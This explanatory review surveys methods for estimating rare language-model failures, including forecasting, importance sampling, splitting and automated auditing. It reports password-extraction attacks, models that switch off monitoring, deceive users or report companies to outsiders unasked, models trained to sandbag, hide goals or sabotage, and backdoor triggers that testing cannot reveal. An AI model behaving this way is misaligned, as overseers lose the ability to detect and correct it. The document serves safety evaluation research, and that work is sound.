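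In the main version of this experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, has a one-token password in its system prompt and an instruction never to reveal it. Most prompts are moderately difficult attempts to extract the password. About 0.3% end in token strings that an optimisation program selected to make the model leak the password. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment set of 891 contains about three. Schwarzer and Niekum trained on 33 passwords and measured the results on seven others.

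This training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 20 for training the model directly to leak less or adjusting the forecast afterwards. Both kinds of training cut the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, at which point the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters. A more practical advantage of this training was that it changed the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations less than a hundredth as much as direct training did.

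The other experiment used a program that finds its way across an eight-by-eight grid. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, so a test set of 96 layouts usually had none of these and a deployment set of 1,920 had about three. The risk score was how far the program fell short of the best possible result. Training for predictable failures reduced the worst shortfall by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for direct training. It reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for direct training. After a further adjustment to the forecasts, these error reductions were 52-fold for training for predictable failures and 26-fold for direct training.

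The benefit may shrink in larger models. With Qwen3-8B, which has about 13 times as many weights, the squared error fell by a factor of only 1.44 over three runs, partly because the original forecasts were already better. Both experiments also included the rare kind of failure in the training data. A developer can do the same for optimised attack strings, but not for a hidden trigger nobody has discovered.

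### Forecasting unseen paraphrases

Angell and colleagues made a more modest forecast using the paraphrased harmful requests described earlier. They wanted the probability that at least one of n new requests would have a failure probability above a threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of requests at or below the threshold, and the new requests are independent draws from the same distribution, then

P(at least one above τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

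An evaluator can use the tested requests to estimate F(τ), the fraction of requests whose failure probability is above τ. If one in 1,000 requests has a failure probability above 10%, for example, 1,000 new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one such request.

Angell and colleagues made the forecast from a random 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases, checked it against the other 70%, and found it reliable at different thresholds. They used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, which is an advantage over most of Anthropic's experiments, where the estimate was for one fixed sentence.

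It was a fairly easy test, however. The second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. With 25 paraphrases of each request, a random split also puts some versions of almost every request in both groups, so the second group contained few new subjects. If no tested request is above the threshold, the observed share above it is zero, and so is the forecast. To forecast failure probabilities higher than those in the test, an evaluator still has to extend the tail, which adds uncertainty.

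### More contexts or different ones

All of these forecasts are about what happens when a model meets more contexts of the same kind. Anthropic assumed that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when they don't. In its experiments on dangerous knowledge, one model wrote all the prompts for a given substance from the same instructions. Real attackers differ from one another, and they change their approach when something works.

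In the worked example, the line predicted about six failures over 100,000 contexts. Suppose someone posts a prompt with a failure probability of 0.1 online, and it grows to 1% of use. That prompt alone would cause about 100 failures. The forecast for the worst context could still be right, but the forecast of total failures would be far too low, because that forecast depends on bad contexts staying rare.

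The forecasts also have not been tested at the scale of a real deployment. Anthropic's deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sets, because the researchers needed to know the true answer. They think forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. But on a logarithmic scale, going from 1,000 contexts to a day of ChatGPT traffic at the June 2025 volume is more than twice as far as the longest forecast they checked, so any bend in the line could cause a larger error.

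Anthropic suggests building test sets from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast while the model is in use. If the highest failure probability rises faster than forecast, the company could act before the first serious failure.

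## Estimating probabilities too small to observe directly

A forecast of the worst cases starts from the failure probability of each test context, but many of these probabilities are too small to estimate by counting failures. In the repeated tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful requests on a single try and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 tries. Part of the increase may come from different settings, because the model chose the most probable token at every step in the single try but not in the 10,000 tries.

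This experiment required about 3.1 million answers from each model, but 10,000 answers per request are still too few to reveal the rarest failures. To measure such small probabilities, evaluators have to deliberately make failures common and then correct their estimates for the increase.

### Borrowing failures from another model

Suppose a chatbot has a 0.0001 chance of explaining how to forge a passport when someone asks. An evaluator who collects 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. In most of the remaining cases, the evaluator sees one failure and estimates the probability as 0.002, which is 20 times too high.

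Importance sampling gets round this with a second model, called the proposal model, which writes similar answers but fails half the time. Among 500 of its answers, the evaluator finds about 250 failures. Since one half is the proposal model's failure rate and not the chatbot's, the evaluator gives each answer x a weight:

w(x) = p(x | c) / q(x | c)

Here p(x | c) is the chatbot's probability of writing exactly that answer in context c, and q(x | c) is the proposal model's. The evaluator can calculate both by running the finished text through the two models, so the chatbot never has to write the answer itself. If the proposal model makes every failure 5,000 times as likely, each one has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. For k answers, the estimate is

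(1/k) × sum of w(x) × h(x, c) over the k answers

where h is the grader's verdict, as before. In the example this is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, which gives 0.0001, the correct figure. The estimate would typically be off by only about 4.5%. Direct sampling would need some five million answers to do as well.

The ideal proposal model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the chatbot's own failures. Every answer would then have the same weight, equal to the chatbot's probability of failure, so a single answer would be enough to estimate it. Nobody can build such a model without already knowing what the failures are, so Angell and colleagues look for the closest approximation they can build.

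The researchers make refusals rarer by altering the internal activity of the model under test as it runs. This technique, called steering, requires no further training, and its strength can be varied. To keep the result close to the original model, they can blend the steered and original models' probabilities for each token, or let the steered model write only the beginning of an answer and the original model write the rest. In the second case, the later tokens have the same probability under both models, so those probabilities cancel out of the weight.

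To choose among these settings, they collected answers from a random mixture of them, kept the harmful answers, and weighted each by the same kind of ratio. They then selected the setting that made the heavily weighted answers most probable. They did this with a tenth of the requests, then used a single setting for all the requests.

### When the weights mislead

Real proposal models change the probabilities of different failures by different factors. In one of Llama-3.1-8B's failures, the answer warned that making a fake passport is illegal and then gave general steps "for educational purposes". Suppose nine in ten of the chatbot's failures include a warning like this, but the proposal model gives instructions with a warning in only 0.1% of its answers and instructions without one in 49.9%.

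| Kind of failure | Chatbot's probability | Proposal model's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.00001 | 0.499 | 0.00002 |
| With a warning | 0.00009 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

There is a 61% chance that 500 answers from the proposal model contain no failures that include a warning. The estimate is then about 0.00001, ten times too low. If one such failure turns up, its large weight raises the estimate to about 0.00019, nearly twice the true figure. The average over many repetitions would be correct, but most evaluators run the test once, and most of them would get an estimate that is far too low.

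If a few answers carry most of the total weight, that is a warning sign. But in the 61% of cases where the heavily weighted answers never appear, the evaluator sees about 250 failures with nearly equal weights and has no reason to suspect a problem. Mixing some of the original model into the proposal model helps, because any answer the original could write then remains possible.

Long answers make the weights less stable, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If one model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% higher than the other, the ratio for the whole answer is about 14,000. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations with several turns, where the ratios for all the turns multiply together. They tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

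### How much sampling it saves

On the harmful requests, 1,000 answers from the proposal model generally gave the same estimates as 10,000 direct answers. Overall, Angell and colleagues report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. In the idealised passport example the reduction was 10,000-fold, so uneven weights evidently make the method much less efficient.

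They also tried the method on harmless questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. When asked about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes said it could find no information and sometimes gave a Latin name and a home in the Indo-Pacific. With 20 questions for each kind of misbehaviour, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. It helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

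Each reference figure in these comparisons came from 10,000 direct answers, so the lowest it could be above zero was one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no failures in those answers. A request with a true failure probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing at least one failure and being included, and its reference figure is then at least ten times too high. Some apparent errors near one in 10,000 may therefore be errors in the reference figures.

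The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a model that a company offers only through a website, although the company can.

### When the rare thing is the context

Importance sampling of answers doesn't help with a brittle model, which fails every time in a few contexts that the evaluator may never draw. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. They removed chance from the answers by having the model always choose its most probable next token. The quantity to estimate is then

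P(M(x) = t), with x drawn at random from D

where M(x) is the token the model chooses after input x, t is a particular target token and D is a precisely specified distribution of inputs. One of their eight distributions consists of random fragments of Python code that end with a colon. Another has "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers. Each was small enough to be run on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, which gave a direct count of how often every token came out. For each distribution, the paper selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimator a budget of 65,536 runs. Direct sampling with that budget would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion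 event.

Two of their estimators search for inputs that produce the target token. The simpler one calculates how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's score. It then samples inputs from a distribution that favours the helpful tokens and reweights the results. Since it treats each position separately, it can miss combinations. For example, if the target becomes likely only when the last two tokens match, no single token looks helpful.

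The other search takes a random walk through the possible inputs. It changes one token at a time, favours changes that raise the target's score, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes it visit inputs in known proportions. It can therefore find useful combinations of tokens. It did worse than the simpler search on the smaller models but better on the larger ones, probably because combinations matter more in them.

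Any estimator of this sort gives zero if it never finds an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton therefore designed another method that doesn't have to find one. Just before a model chooses a token, its internal activity is a list of numbers (512 in these models). The method records this list for n random inputs and splits each list into a part that lies along a direction leading towards the target token and a part that contains everything else. It then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other input, and counts how many of these combinations would produce the target.

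With 65,536 inputs, pairing the two parts in every possible way gives about 4.3 billion combinations, so even a one-in-a-billion event should occur about four times. But the method assumes that the parts are independent, and Wu and Hilton choose the split so that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Suppose each part reaches an extreme value in one input in 10,000, and the model outputs the target only when both do. If the parts are independent, that happens once in 100 million inputs. If the same inputs make both parts extreme, it happens once in 10,000, and if no input makes both extreme, it never happens. The correlation over all inputs could be close to zero in each case, because so few inputs are extreme.

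Both searches gave better estimates than recombining the activity, and all three beat direct sampling. A cruder method that fitted a bell curve to the target's score was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. The best method depended on the kind of input. The random walk did well on strings of hexadecimal digits, and the simpler search did much better on Spanish words.

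This experiment leaves out much of what makes real failures hard to estimate. A company worried about a single token could block it, as Wu and Hilton point out, whereas serious failures usually take many tokens or actions. The experiment's inputs were also strings of independently chosen tokens, which hardly resemble conversations.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. An evaluator might draw 1,000 contexts and score each by how close the model comes to failing. The evaluator keeps the 100 highest and copies them until there are 1,000 again. Each copy then undergoes small random changes, and the evaluator rejects any change that takes its score below the cutoff. The new set represents the worst tenth of all contexts. The highest-scoring tenth of that set represents the worst hundredth, and so on. If the cutoff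 after six stages is the point at which the model fails, the failure probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

The six sets contain 6,000 contexts, though the random changes require extra runs. If the contexts within each set were independent, the estimate would typically be off by about 23%, and direct sampling would need about 19 million contexts to be as accurate. In practice the error is larger, because many contexts in a set descend from the same few survivors.

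Splitting works only if the score rises on the way to a failure. If the failure has a hidden trigger, such as one exact password, a nearly correct password may score no higher than any other wrong one. The contexts the evaluator keeps at each stage would then be no closer to the password than the ones discarded.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to a model's internal activity instead of its text. The score is the target token's margin over the highest-ranked alternative, so the target ranks first when the score is above zero. Text is hard to change gradually because replacing one word can change the score abruptly, whereas the numbers inside a model can be changed by any small amount.

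The random changes have to keep the numbers realistic. Parulekar and Liu fitted a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to the activity that ordinary inputs produce, and used it to pull each copy back towards typical values. In their tuning experiments, versions that used a bell curve instead typically had about five times the error by their measure.

The fitted distribution also treats the 512 numbers as independent once the method has rescaled them and removed their correlations. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this assumption, and trace some severe underestimates on hexadecimal strings to a poor fit in the tails. The method may also find internal states that no text could produce, and so count failures that no user could cause.

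### What an underestimate costs

Parulekar and Liu tested their method on Wu and Hilton's three models. The searches through inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Recombining the activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more between tokens.

The best method therefore depends on which errors are worse. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a standard formula. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the penalty is

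r − ln r − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4. Even an estimate 1,000 times too high has a smaller penalty (5.9) than one ten times too low.

An estimate of zero makes the penalty infinite. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by fitting a curve that adjusted each method's estimates, but fitting the curve requires the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that an evaluator would not have these in practice. Their measure gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty, and has a setting for how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

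When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination beat splitting because it usually overestimated. A developer deciding whether a model could cause a catastrophe might reasonably prefer recombination, but one choosing which of 50 possible problems to investigate first might prefer splitting, since recombination would overestimate the probabilities of the rarest problems.

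The reference probabilities were uncertain too. An event with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference probability could easily be off by half. This error is small compared with the methods' errors for individual tokens, but it affects comparisons of average performance on the rarest tokens.

### A random walk through possible answers

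In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted a technique that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. They gave TinyStories-8M, a model with eight million weights, one fixed prompt, which was the opening of a children's story about a rhinoceros. The model was meant to write simple text, so they treated text that was very hard to read as a failure. They measured difficulty with a standard formula based on average word and sentence length.

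The method begins with an ordinary 100-token continuation of the story. It cuts the text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and compares the reading difficulty of the two versions. The chance of accepting the new version is

min(1, e^(b × (new difficulty − old difficulty)))

where b sets how strongly the method favours difficult text. When b is 1, it always accepts a harder version, and it accepts a version that is two points easier about 14% of the time. Because it sometimes accepts easier text, it can leave a dead end. A sequence like this, in which each step depends only on the one before, is a Markov chain.

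Dorman and colleagues increased b in ten steps and used negative values to explore very easy text. They combined the samples from all the settings and weighted them to recover the model's original probabilities. This works like importance sampling, but the proposal is the original model biased towards more difficult answers, so it doesn't require building a second model.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* compares its method with direct sampling of 4.2 million continuations, which required about the same number of tokens. Direct sampling produced few or no examples at the extremes. According to the paper's conference summary, the method needed about eight million generations to find and study continuations that should occur only once in a hundred trillion.

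Some of the text that scored as hardest was nonsense. One story introduced a friend whose name began "Trurururu" and repeated "ru" dozens of times. A word that long greatly raises the difficulty score, even though the story isn't intellectually demanding. The model could really produce these continuations, but the formula overrated their difficulty. If a company used an automatic judge of harmfulness in the same way, it would need people to check whether the rarest "harmful" answers were actually harmful.

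The smallest estimates are also uncertain. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some changed by nearly their full value. They think these figures probably have the right order of magnitude. The chain may need many more steps if the difficult answers fall into separate groups, because it has to pass through ordinary text to move between them.

The main method needs only a model's answers, so outsiders could in principle use it on a commercial model if the service lets them write the start of an answer for the model to continue. Analysing a single prompt took about a billion tokens, which Google processes in a few seconds according to its reported figures. If a failure is simply present or absent, evaluators must first find a score that rises gradually as answers get closer to it.

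In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also sample only from the original model. Their method generates many answers at once and periodically shifts computation to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event. They report that it is more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. Answers that look harmless until the last line would presumably still be hard to catch.

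### When only the replies are visible

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures without access to the model's internals or output probabilities. They study behaviour that wastes computing power, such as extremely long or repetitive replies. A provider may pay for every token, so one very long reply can cost far more than an ordinary one.

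Their method needs a way to make small changes to a prompt, so it starts with a short list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve and turns them into text using the vocabulary of a second, openly available model. The same numbers always give the same prompt, and changing them slightly may change a few of its tokens. The method then gives the prompt to the model under test and records the length or repetitiveness of the reply.

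From there it proceeds by multilevel splitting. It keeps the prompts with the longest replies, varies their numbers and raises the cutoff until some replies reach a chosen limit. If each completed stage keeps a share p₀, and n of the N prompts in the final set reach the limit after s stages, the estimate is

p₀^s × n/N

Suppose three stages each keep a tenth of the prompts, and 20 of the last 50 prompts produce replies over the limit. After about 200 queries, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 20/50, or one in 2,500. With only 50 prompts per set, an estimate like this would typically be off by about 75%, even if the prompts in each set were independent.

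Eshra and colleagues report needing as few as 200 queries to produce severe waste and estimate its probability. They tested ten open models on both kinds of waste, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on overlong replies. These models are much closer to the ones people use than those in Wu and Hilton's experiment.

The prompts are strings of tokens selected by a formula, not questions from users, and the estimates varied considerably with the model that supplied the vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the estimates as a controlled way to compare models rather than as predictions of how often the behaviour will occur in use. A company could use them to find out which of two models is more prone to runaway replies on the same strange prompts, but not to forecast its bill for the next month.

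The method also assumes that a prompt always gets the same reply. Commercial services don't guarantee that even at temperature zero, so a prompt that passes a cutoff may fall below it on a second try.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Smallest probability reached | Models tested | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Answers only | About one in the number of answers | Any | None on average, but it usually gives zero for very rare failures |
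| Importance sampling with a steered model | Weights | Checked to about 1 in 10,000; estimates as low as 5 in a trillion | Five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B | Usually too low if the proposal model misses a common kind of failure |
| Search through inputs | Weights and exact input probabilities | 1 in a billion | One to four layers | Often zero for the rarest events |
| Recombined internal activity | Weights | 1 in a billion | One to four layers | Too high, especially for the rarest events |
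| Splitting on internal activity | Weights | 1 in a billion | One to four layers | Smaller on average, but errors vary widely; depends on the fitted distribution |
| Markov chain over answers | Answers, and a way to continue partial ones | Estimated at 1 in 100 trillion | Eight million weights | Too few steps can distort the extremes |
| Splitting with replies only | Answers only | Depends on the number of stages | Ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Results depend on how the method generates prompts |

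The table contains two kinds of probability. The steered model and the Markov chain estimate the probability of rare answers to a fixed prompt, while the searches, the methods that use internal activity and the replies-only method estimate the probability of rare inputs. A company that wanted its system's overall failure rate would need to combine the two, for example by estimating the failure probability of each context in a random sample and extrapolating the tail of those estimates to a larger deployment.

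Nobody could check the two smallest figures by direct sampling. An evaluator would need about 100 trillion continuations to expect one of Dorman and colleagues' rarest cases. It would be more practical to take methods with different biases, check each on failures common enough to count, and then see whether they agree on the same model.

### Estimating without sampling

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that work from a model's internals, even though searching gave better results in their experiment. Some failures are practically impossible to find by searching, but their probabilities are easy to estimate. For example, the model described earlier misbehaves only when the hash of its context is all zeros. Anyone who knows how the model works can treat the hash as random and calculate the probability of misbehaviour directly, without finding such a context.

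They suggest using this kind of estimate to look for a model that behaves well only until it recognises real use. An evaluator would specify a distribution of inputs so broad that every input the model might meet in use has some probability, however small. For example, a string of random digits could contain the prime factors of RSA-2048, even though no sample ever would. The evaluator would then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action over that distribution. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be very strict, because almost any short output will occasionally appear by accident over such a broad range of inputs.

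If the estimated probability of failure varied smoothly with the model's weights, developers could also train the model to reduce it. With an estimator that searches for bad inputs, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do. An estimator that didn't need failure examples would give developers a new way to make failures rarer.

Wu and Hilton's recombination method is only a first step because it still has to record the model's activity on sample inputs. If a hidden trigger activates a part of the model that stayed constant on every sample, recombining the samples will never activate that part.

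Newer work by Hilton, Paul Christiano and others uses a method that doesn't require running a network on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the distribution's shape. It tracks the shape with numbers called cumulants, which include the average and the variance and also describe features such as lopsidedness. At the last layer, it can estimate the network's average output.

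According to Parulekar and Liu, this approach can beat sampling, including when estimating the probability that an output exceeds a rarely reached threshold. So far, though, it applies only to untrained networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Training gives a language model intricate structure that random weights lack. A hidden trigger would be part of that structure, so the results don't show that the method could detect one.

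## Searching for failures, and what an unsuccessful search shows

Evaluators who can't estimate how likely a failure is can still search for one. A tester who wants to know whether a model will ever reveal a password can ask for it, see which wordings come closest, rework those and ask again. If the tester drew contexts at random from real use, the share that failed would estimate the failure rate. In a search, it doesn't, because the tester bases new attempts on the most promising earlier ones. If 400 of 5,000 attempts get the password, the 8% reflects the tester's skill and persistence, and the rate among ordinary users could be practically zero.

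Anthropic's forecasting researchers point out that a search can go wrong in two ways. It can find a failure that is too rare ever to occur in practice, such as one that needs forty particular random-looking tokens. Whether to hold that against the model depends on which inputs should count. A search can also miss failures that will occur. A tester who tries only single messages in English won't find a failure that needs a Welsh document or thirty turns of conversation. Even a tester who looks in the right place may stop too soon, like a walker in fog who stops at the top of a small hill, unaware of the mountain behind it.

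Testers can reduce the first error by sampling after they search. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find single messages that made six open models misbehave, and sorted the results into more than 1,300 patterns. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Inkling made a sexual proposition in response to a question about cleaning grout. Much more seriously, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged a user with large medical bills to commit suicide for the family's sake.

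Chowdhury and colleagues then sampled many answers to estimate how often each behaviour occurred. Some appeared about 1% of the time and others consistently. These figures are estimates of Q(c), the probability that the prompts found by the search produce the failure. To predict how many people will encounter the behaviour, a developer also needs D(c), the share of use that such prompts make up, which neither the search nor the sampling measures.

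A grader's errors matter more in a search than in a random sample. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will rarely do so in a small sample, but a search that pursues whatever the grader flags may home in on those answers. An early version of the WeirdChat grader counted advice to put ice on the skin as a recommendation of self-harm. Over several rounds, people labelled transcripts from the search, and a language model rewrote the grader's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched their labels.

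### Models that audit other models

Developers increasingly use language models to search for failures. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool for this. A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a few sentences that describe a situation to test. In one seed, an AI learns from a hospital's files that administrators will shut down any AI that favours expensive treatments. The researcher wants to see whether the AI will switch off the monitoring before it recommends one.

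An auditor, which is itself a language model, fills in the details by writing the system prompt and the user's messages and making up the results of any tools the model under test calls. If that model refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as self-preservation and deception of the user. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores, revises the seed and runs it again.

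Anthropic tried 111 seeds on 14 models and found deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. Some models also tried to report a company's wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. In follow-up experiments, they sometimes tried to report the company even when it had done nothing wrong, for example when it was secretly releasing clean water into the ocean. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the models were partly responding to the kind of story they seemed to be in.

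The judge and the auditor both make mistakes. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as the auditor, confused itself with the model under test in about 10% of transcripts.

The scores are not failure rates either. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that they depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out a behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. Adding fifty seeds about blackmail would probably raise every model's blackmail score. Comparing models on the same seeds is more informative.

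Petri 2.0 is also designed to make tests harder for models to recognise. A classifier checks the auditor's planned actions and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Together with more realistic seeds, this reduced signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. But the researchers had also moved opportunities for misbehaviour deeper into the task and surrounded them with routine material. Some models seem to have missed these opportunities, and a model that misses one can score as well as a model that notices it and chooses not to misbehave.

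In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The average score on their measure of how well an audit passes for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in how often the models cheated. Anthropic has since added an option to run Petri's tests with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software, and has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of AI companies.

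Making test scenarios more realistic doesn't help with situations that nobody thought to test. In 2025 Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at producing variations on one that a person had written. The seed scenarios that people write therefore largely determine which situations an audit covers.

### Finding typical failures

Developers who want to fix a failure need examples of how the model really fails, and a search may give them something else. A tester who tells a model to swear will get plenty of swearing, but it may look nothing like the occasional swear word in an ordinary answer. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, compared methods for producing failures that are typical of a model's own. (A good proposal model for importance sampling has to do the same thing.)

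They first needed a large supply of real failures. They sampled 50 million short answers to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, and checked them for seven things that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing, Chinese characters or mentions of goblins. They chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. Then they measured two kinds of error in each method:

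coverage error = average of ln[p(y) / q(y)] over the model's real failures

realism error = average of ln[q(y) / p(y)] over the method's failures

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y among the model's real failures, and q(y) is its probability among the failures the method produces. The coverage error is high if the method misses ways the model really fails, and the realism error is high if the method produces failures that the model would hardly ever produce. If the two distributions match, both errors are zero.

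One prompt was a question about what "get sandbagged" means, and about one answer in 18,000 contained a particular swear word. In the real failures that Xun and colleagues show, the word appears in the middle of a confused but otherwise ordinary definition. The best of several system prompts produced an insult followed by nonsense. Its realism error was 25.2, which means its failures were typically about 90 billion times as probable with that system prompt as among the model's real failures. Steering the model's internal activity produced gibberish.

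Training the model further on its own real failures gave the closest match, with a realism error of 4.3, or a factor of about 74. But this took 3.7 million runs of the model, and that many ordinary answers would include about 200 real failures anyway.

Results over all 21 tasks were similar. Low-compute methods, such as steering and writing prompts, improved little after about 100,000 runs. Training on real failures caught up with them after about a million runs and kept improving, and no other training method clearly did better. Xun and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is both efficient and faithful to how the model really fails.

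A tiny model that gives answers of at most 50 tokens is an easy case in some ways, so better results on realistic problems seem unlikely. The low-compute methods also had large errors on two models with around 30 billion weights. All the methods Xun and colleagues tried did worse on two behaviours that need a judge, one of which was encouraging suicide. The failures a search finds can therefore prove that a problem exists and still mislead developers about what it will look like in use.

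### Planting faults to test the searchers

When a search finds nothing, the model may have no serious fault, or it may have one that the searchers missed. Researchers can measure how often searchers miss faults by planting some. They train a model to have a secret goal or habit and to avoid admitting it, then see whether the searchers can work out what it is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games with human auditors. In one, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025, three of four teams discovered the model's hidden goal. In the other, the researchers had trained some models to underperform on purpose, and the auditors could not identify those models just by sending messages and reading the replies.

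People can't usefully play the same game twice, because they learn the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes automated auditors that can start afresh each time. One had tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data, and Anthropic found that both were key to winning Marks's game. But the auditor succeeded in only 13% of attempts, partly because it fixated on early guesses. When Anthropic ran many attempts and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the attempts were independent, four would be enough to include at least one success 43% of the time, so either the auditor made the same mistakes in many attempts or pooling sometimes missed the right answer.

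Another automated auditor, which held hundreds of conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to review the suspicious transcripts. One reader commented that the auditor missed some of the more dangerous behaviours, including deliberately doing poor research and writing code that only appears to pass its tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

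| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Extra tools sometimes made the auditor perform worse. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

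The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time against models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The rate was 22.2% for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had received the stronger training. Nobody knows which group a model with an accidental fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model.

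A success rate also doesn't measure false alarms. An auditor that has to make ten guesses will make ten even if the model has no planted fault. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, therefore tested two harmless models alongside three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but a method that missed 60% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 6% of the time. These saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

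### Triggers that no search can find

Better auditors would presumably find more of these planted behaviours, but there are some faults that no tester can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who trains a classifier can hide a trigger in it that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. A person with a secret key can change the classifier's answer by slightly altering an input. Without the key, a tester can't find even one input on which the classifier behaves differently from a version without the trigger.

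The proof assumes that the tester can only send inputs and look at the outputs, and doesn't have enough computing power to forge digital signatures, the codes that computers use to check that a software update is genuine. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, in certain simple kinds of model, a trigger can stay hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. This stronger result further assumes that some mathematical problems are hard to solve.

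These results concern what a malicious developer could do, and ordinary training seems very unlikely to produce a check for a secret signature by accident. But simpler triggers can also escape testing, as in the earlier example of a model that waits for a future date.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with simpler triggers that survived safety training. Researchers have since concentrated on measuring how well auditors can uncover planted behaviour. Auditors sometimes get a model to reveal its trigger. Some of the AuditBench models give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else, so the auditor rarely found the behaviour by chatting with them. But when it had the models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the auditor identified the behaviour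 in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

### Ways round the limit

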